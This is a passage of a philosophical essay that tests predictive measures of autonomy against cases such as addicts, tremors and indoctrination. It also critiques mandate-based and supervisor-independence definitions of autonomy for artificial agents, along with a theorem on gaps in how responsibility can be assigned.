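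The problem does not depend on Kant's view of inclination. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He takes the drug anyway, so his conduct comes from his own craving but goes against his will. If the craving comes every second day, starting on a random day, and he takes the drug on exactly those days, his A is 1 bit. An addict who is happy with his craving and takes the drug on the same schedule also has an A of 1 bit.

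The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts "coherentist" if they hold that a person governs an action when her motives agree with her own view of them. On a strict version, an addict who doesn't want his craving does not govern himself, while one who is happy to have it does, even though neither could resist. Predictive measures can't detect this difference, because the addicts' opinions of their cravings don't affect what they do.

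A regular tremor is as predictable from its own past as a pendulum, so its A is high. But Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* that the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease are not actions, although her own body produces them. They define an agent as something that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is an active source of its interaction with them, and regulates that interaction according to its own norms. The tremor fails the last condition because it doesn't serve or violate any goal of hers.

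A defender of the measure could draw the boundary inside the person, so that the system is the addict's view of which desires should move him and the craving is part of the environment. The unwilling addict's A then correctly falls to 0, because his view adds nothing to a prediction that already takes the craving into account. But the happy addict's A also falls to 0, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. A coherentist would say that the happy addict governs himself, so on that view the measure would now be wrong about him instead of the unwilling addict.

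It is also unclear what would justify such a boundary. If an army dictates a president's decisions, anyone can tell the army from the president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single person does not contain two standpoints that can be identified independently in this way. We would already need a theory of what belongs to her own point of view to say which motives are external to her.

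The argument therefore uses "itself" in two senses. If an agent's self is everything inside the boundary, A may measure what comes from it, but Kant's shopkeeper, the unwilling addict and the tremor count against the first premise. If the self is only the agent's reason or considered point of view, the first premise becomes plausible, but the second fails because A also counts the effects of her cravings and tremors.

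### Responding to reasons

On another family of accounts, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. Many of those reasons are facts about the outside world, so a person who responds to them well is, to that extent, easier to predict from her surroundings.

Imagine a doctor who chooses between two drugs. A test shows which drug will work for each patient, and the result is equally likely to favour either one. For some patients, chosen at random, she follows the test. For the rest, she repeats her last prescription out of habit.

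| Share of patients for whom she follows the test | A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

A doctor's A is lower the better she responds to the evidence. Someone who thinks self-governance requires responding to reasons would rank these doctors in the opposite order, or at least would not say that the doctor who always follows the test has lost control of her prescriptions.

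A works better when the reasons depend on what the agent wants. Suppose a hiker at a fork wants to reach either the lake or the summit, and a sign shows which path leads where. If both desires are equally likely and so are both arrangements of the paths, A is 1 bit. Her turn depends on her desire and the sign together, as the lizard's depends on its temperature and the sun, so in this case responding to a reason raises A.

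If the sign instead says the bridge on the left is down, every sensible hiker turns right, so the sign predicts the turn completely and A is 0. A therefore depends on whether different people would respond differently to the same facts. It can be high when people act on personal preferences and low when they act on reasons that apply to everyone. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reason matters for self-governance.

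### Values that someone else implanted

How much history A takes into account matters when someone else gave a person her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone whose education indoctrinated her and left her unable to question her own attitudes. Intuitively, her "programmers" govern her.

Suppose the programmers could have made her either generous or selfish, with equal probability, and she has acted on the result ever since. Like the memory bit that a passer-by set, her value contributes 1 bit to A if the history leaves out the programmers and nothing if it includes them. Comparing her with a woman whose parents brought her up to be generous, and who has often thought about whether they were right, casts doubt on the second answer. If the woman's upbringing settled the matter, including it in the history reduces her A to 0 too.

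Changing the length of the history never distinguishes the two women for the right reason. Each woman gets 1 bit if the history begins after both had acquired their values, and 0 if it covers the periods in which they acquired them. A history that begins after one woman had acquired her values but before the other had would distinguish them only by when they acquired those values. The result would be reversed if the programmers had worked on a small child and the other woman had become generous at thirty.

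The two extremes, a short history and a complete one, match existing philosophical positions. Strict coherentists think that where a person's attitudes came from is irrelevant to whether she governs herself, which fits a short history. Incompatibilists hold that a person does not govern an action if outside causes beyond her control fully explain it. A complete history fits that view, since in a deterministic world it would leave nobody with any A. In a world with some randomness, Albantakis's worry about long histories applies, because any remaining A may reflect only stored noise, which few incompatibilists would accept as a person's contribution to her own life.

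Most people would want to know whether the indoctrinated woman could change her mind if she found a good reason to. A record of her conduct can't show this unless such a reason has come up. Someone who has never heard a good argument for selfishness and someone who could not follow one may behave identically all their lives. One could tell them apart by presenting the argument, as one can test a clock by resetting it.

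### The gliding bird

A gliding bird gets most of the energy for its flight from the wind and only now and then makes a small movement of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues use this example to argue against the idea that an agent is whatever provides the energy for its actions. They then consider statistical measures of influence. Someone who dives into the sea and someone who falls off a cliff differ physically only for a split second, after which gravity and air determine both paths. The statistics might therefore not show that the dive was an action unless there were a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives. Shirt-Ediss uses the bird to criticize the measures of autonomy, arguing that statistics will struggle to identify the bird as the source of its own activity when its interventions are so small.

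A calculation shows how much of this difficulty depends on timescale. Suppose the wind pushes a bird one step east or west at each moment, with equal probability, and the bird's destination is equally likely to be in either direction. At one moment in a hundred, chosen at random, the bird steers towards its destination regardless of the wind. If A counts only what the destination adds to a prediction of the bird's movement, A is 0.005 bits from one moment to the next.

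Over a thousand moments, however, an observer with a full record of the wind can work out where the wind alone would have carried the bird. The bird will almost certainly have ended up to one side of that point, and the side shows which way it was going. Over this interval, knowing the destination adds about 0.99 bits of predictive information. Predictive measures can therefore detect the bird's influence on its path, provided that the researcher records its destination and looks far enough ahead.

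A bird whose destination is always downwind is a harder case. It never needs to steer, so A is 0 over any interval. The bird might still reasonably be said to be flying to its destination, while a leaf on the same wind is only drifting there, because the bird would correct its course if the wind changed, even though the wind never does.

Barandiaran and colleagues' own solution allows such a bird to count as an agent. They start with the usual system-environment loop and add a third equation for the conditions under which the two affect each other. The agent can change some of those conditions, and for a limited time the change depends on the agent's state. For example, a diver's muscle movements at the edge take her from solid ground into free fall, whereas the same movements away from the edge would only carry her forwards. An agent must be able to make such changes at certain times, but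 it doesn't have to make them constantly.

One could measure part of this by testing how well the agent's state predicts changes in the conditions. That would work for a wing angle. But Barandiaran and colleagues warn that some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't simply be redescribed as additional variables.

### Attempts to save the argument

The most modest reply is that A measures something necessary but not sufficient for self-governance. The tremor and the unwilling addict would then not be counterexamples, since a necessary condition can be met without self-governance. But the doctor who always follows the test has an A of 0, as does the honest shopkeeper once her neighbours know her character. If either governs herself, a positive A isn't necessary for self-governance.

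A causal condition is more plausible. It requires that something about a person make a difference to what she does, and it is hard to see how anyone could govern herself otherwise. The doctor meets this condition, because her prescriptions would change if someone replaced her commitment to evidence with a commitment to the cheapest drug. The condition rules out the puppet with a hidden controller but little else. Even a thermostat meets it, since changing its setting changes how it behaves.

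Another reply is that critics have applied the measure to the wrong variables. The doctor's state should include her standards of evidence, and the bird's should include its destination. This is good advice and solves the problem of the bird that steers, but the addicts show that it can't settle what belongs to the self. The philosophical dispute is about which attitudes represent a person's own point of view. Once that is decided, the measure can at best show how much those attitudes help predict her behaviour.

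The third option is to add conditions. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described autonomy as the ability to act "without being forced so to do by some outside power". Shirt-Ediss quotes her as saying that an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour depends on inner mechanisms that are self-generated and specific to it. Boden also thought it important that an agent can modify those mechanisms from within.

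Requiring mechanisms to be self-generated helps with the indoctrinated woman, because her programmers generated her values. But taken strictly, the requirement leads to a regress. If the other woman became generous by reflecting on her upbringing, her habit of reflection must have come from somewhere, probably her parents or a teacher. A workable version has to allow some outside help and explain why indoctrination is the wrong kind.

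Shirt-Ediss gives the condition a more literal meaning. A cell constantly makes the molecules it consists of, whereas a robot's parts come ready-made. Even if the robot learns, its designer gave it that capacity. But making one's own body is different from forming one's own values, since a person whose body repairs itself can still have implanted values.

The ability to modify oneself comes closer to what the indoctrinated woman lacks. Collier's definition also requires an autonomous system to modify its basic functions to improve its chances of survival. Having this ability doesn't raise a system's score on predictive measures, though. Suppose one woman changes her opinion whenever she hears a good argument against it, which happens on half of all days, and another keeps her opinion whatever she hears. The first behaves like the toggle and the second like the memory bit, so A is 1 bit for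 both. The second woman scores higher on self-prediction, and under information flow the first woman's openness to argument counts as dependence on her environment.

Boden's conditions therefore do more than refine predictive independence. Someone who accepts them has to examine how an agent's mechanisms developed and what could change them, and A then adds little to the judgment about the agent's autonomy.

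### Authority instead of prediction

People who demand autonomy for a region are denying that outsiders have the right to rule it, not that outsiders can predict what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person likewise has authority over her own actions simply because she alone can initiate them. Even someone who follows another person's orders does so because she judges that she should. If a patient has decided to take whatever her doctor prescribes, anyone who knows the prescriptions can predict exactly what she will take, but the decision to follow them was hers.

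Authority is also different from power. A president can hold office without being able to decide anything, and a person can have authority over her motives without being able to control them. Predictive and causal measures capture at most power, so even a perfect measure would leave out authority, which is part of what people mean by governing.

Some recent definitions of autonomy for artificial agents depend only on authority. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate authorizes an agent to do specified things on behalf of a principal, who can revoke it. An agent with a principal is "delegated". For example, a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, while one that writes code for a developer is delegated.

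An agent's classification doesn't depend on who set its goals or who owns it. An agent can be autonomous even if someone else gave it all its goals and its owner can switch it off. Dias Ferreira separates the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the power to switch it off because different parties may hold them, as when a customer controls the mandate and a vendor runs the software. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the customer, while switching it off ends its operation. The principal is responsible for a delegated agent's behaviour, and the owner is responsible for an autonomous agent's.

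This is a sensible way to decide who is accountable for an agent, but it is a thin notion of autonomy. If a customer cancels a contract and the vendor forgets to stop the program, the program becomes autonomous upon cancellation without any change in how it works. Dias Ferreira requires every agent to have at least perception, intent and the ability to revise its behaviour, so a timer would not become autonomous in this way.

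In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) define autonomy by where decisions are made, a position between defining it by authority and defining it by prediction. An autonomous agent can receive goals from a user, but decisions must be made mainly within the agent. Trading programs that rigidly carry out a strategy fail this test, so a market full of them is a society of the firms that wrote the strategies. Such a program could still have a high A if its next trade depended on its own record of past trades. To vary autonomy in experiments, however, Lee and colleagues suggest changing the range of actions an agent is permitted to take and how often the platform audits it. Those settings control the agent's authority and supervision, which may have little to do with where its decisions come from.

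### Measuring independence from a supervisor

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proposes a more mathematical measure of how far an artificial agent departs from the person who supervises it. It gives each agent four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Independence of its beliefs from the supervisor's | 1 − mutual information between their beliefs / entropy of the agent's beliefs |
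| Executive | How often it acts outside the supervisor's approval | 1 − probability of an approved action |
| Evaluative | How far its goals differ from the supervisor's | distance between their ratings of outcomes / largest possible distance |
| Social | How much it communicates on its own initiative | self-initiated messages / (self-initiated + directed messages + 1) |

The epistemic score is non-heteronomy as a share of total entropy, with the supervisor's beliefs in place of the environment. It therefore has the same weaknesses. An agent with random beliefs scores 1, and an agent whose supervisor adopts every belief it reports scores 0.

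The executive score, which appears to measure authority, also depends on prediction. An action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it with more than a certain probability, which is 12.5% when there are four options. By this definition, a supervisor who always chooses the first option but would allow any of them has approved only the first. An agent with a mandate to use its own judgement could therefore get a high executive score without exceeding its authority.

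None of the scores distinguishes an agent that is independent in general from one that is independent only of its supervisor. If a hacker took over an agent and gave it beliefs, goals and instructions unrelated to the supervisor's, the agent could score close to 1 on the first two measures while doing exactly what the hacker wanted.

### A limit on assigning responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga use the epistemic and executive scores, but not the evaluative and social ones, to derive a limit on how responsibility can be divided within a group of people and artificial agents. Their theorem applies when influence runs in a loop through at least one person and one artificial agent. For example, a diagnostic program may inform a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose decisions then feed back into the diagnostic program.

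The proof makes three main assumptions. The first is that each artificial agent acts partly on a policy aligned with people and partly on a private policy, whose weight is the executive score. The second is that someone can foresee an outcome to some extent if they affect it, and not at all otherwise. The third is that the feedback in the loop settles into a single stable pattern.

An acceptable division of responsibility must then meet four requirements:

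- Only those who affect an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one share must be more than negligible.
- The shares must add up to 1.

Multiplying an artificial agent's epistemic score by its executive score gives its compound autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in a loop can foresee certain outcomes that only its members affect with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares then add up to at most n(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever

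Λ > 1 − 1/n,

so above that value the shares can't account for the whole outcome.

The loop in the medical example has three members, so the limit on Λ is about 0.67. The diagnostic program's compound autonomy is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment program's is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. With Λ at 0.175, the shares could add up to as much as 2.475, well above the 1 needed to assign all the responsibility. A hypothetical group of traders and trading programs has a Λ of 0.621 and a maximum of 1.137. Raising Λ to 0.70 would lower the maximum to 0.90 and leave a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

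The last step is simple arithmetic, but the step from autonomy to foresight is unsound. Independence limits how much information one agent has about another, but the theorem defines foresight as a probability. Someone with no information about today's weather in a desert can still be 99% sure that it will be dry. Likewise, everyone in a loop could be confident of an outcome that usually occurs, even if the agents were completely independent. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the limit of 1 − Λ omits it.

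The foreseeability requirement also causes problems when no artificial agents are involved. Suppose a man throws a lit match into a barn, with a one-in-ten chance of starting a fire, and the barn burns down. Since he could foresee the fire with a probability of only 0.1, his share of the responsibility can't exceed a tenth. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the other nine-tenths belongs to no one. This conflicts with Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned when there are no loops. Their proof that it can be assigned below the limit assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is false in this case.

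Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. But they calculated each shortfall from the theorem's own formula, so the simulations could not have revealed these problems. They say the tests check internal consistency, not whether the model fits real systems.

If nobody may bear more responsibility than their foresight allows, and nobody in a group foresees much, some responsibility will be left unassigned. Making groups responsible, as Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest, avoids this conclusion, as does the legal practice of holding each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm. Dias Ferreira's principal is responsible because of the mandate, however little she foresaw.

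### When prediction and authority disagree

The following case shows how the two standards differ. Every day, a software agent orders a bakery's flour from one of two mills. It settled on that mill after keeping its own record of deliveries, and either choice was equally likely beforehand. Nobody else knows which mill it chose. On Monday, the agent works under the bakery's mandate. On Tuesday, the bakery revokes the mandate, but the vendor leaves the agent running and it keeps ordering. On Wednesday, the vendor publishes the agent's choice on a web page.

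| Day | Who holds a mandate | Autonomous by the mandate definition | A, given the latest environment state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The bakery | No | 1 |
| Tuesday | Nobody | Yes | 1 |
| Wednesday | Nobody | Yes | 0 |

On Monday, the agent has the highest possible A for a choice between two mills, but someone else has authority over it. On Wednesday, nobody has authority over it, but its A is 0. It chooses a mill the same way on all three days. Reversing its preference would change its orders on any of them, so causal influence doesn't vary with the mandate either.

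The mandate is clearly the better guide to who should pay for Tuesday's flour. The bakery had withdrawn its authorization, so it doesn't matter how predictable the order was. The mandate cannot show whether the agent's record of deliveries still affects its choice, but an intervention would. Neither standard shows whether the agent has its own view about which preferences should move it, and the coherentist account holds that self-governance begins with such a view.
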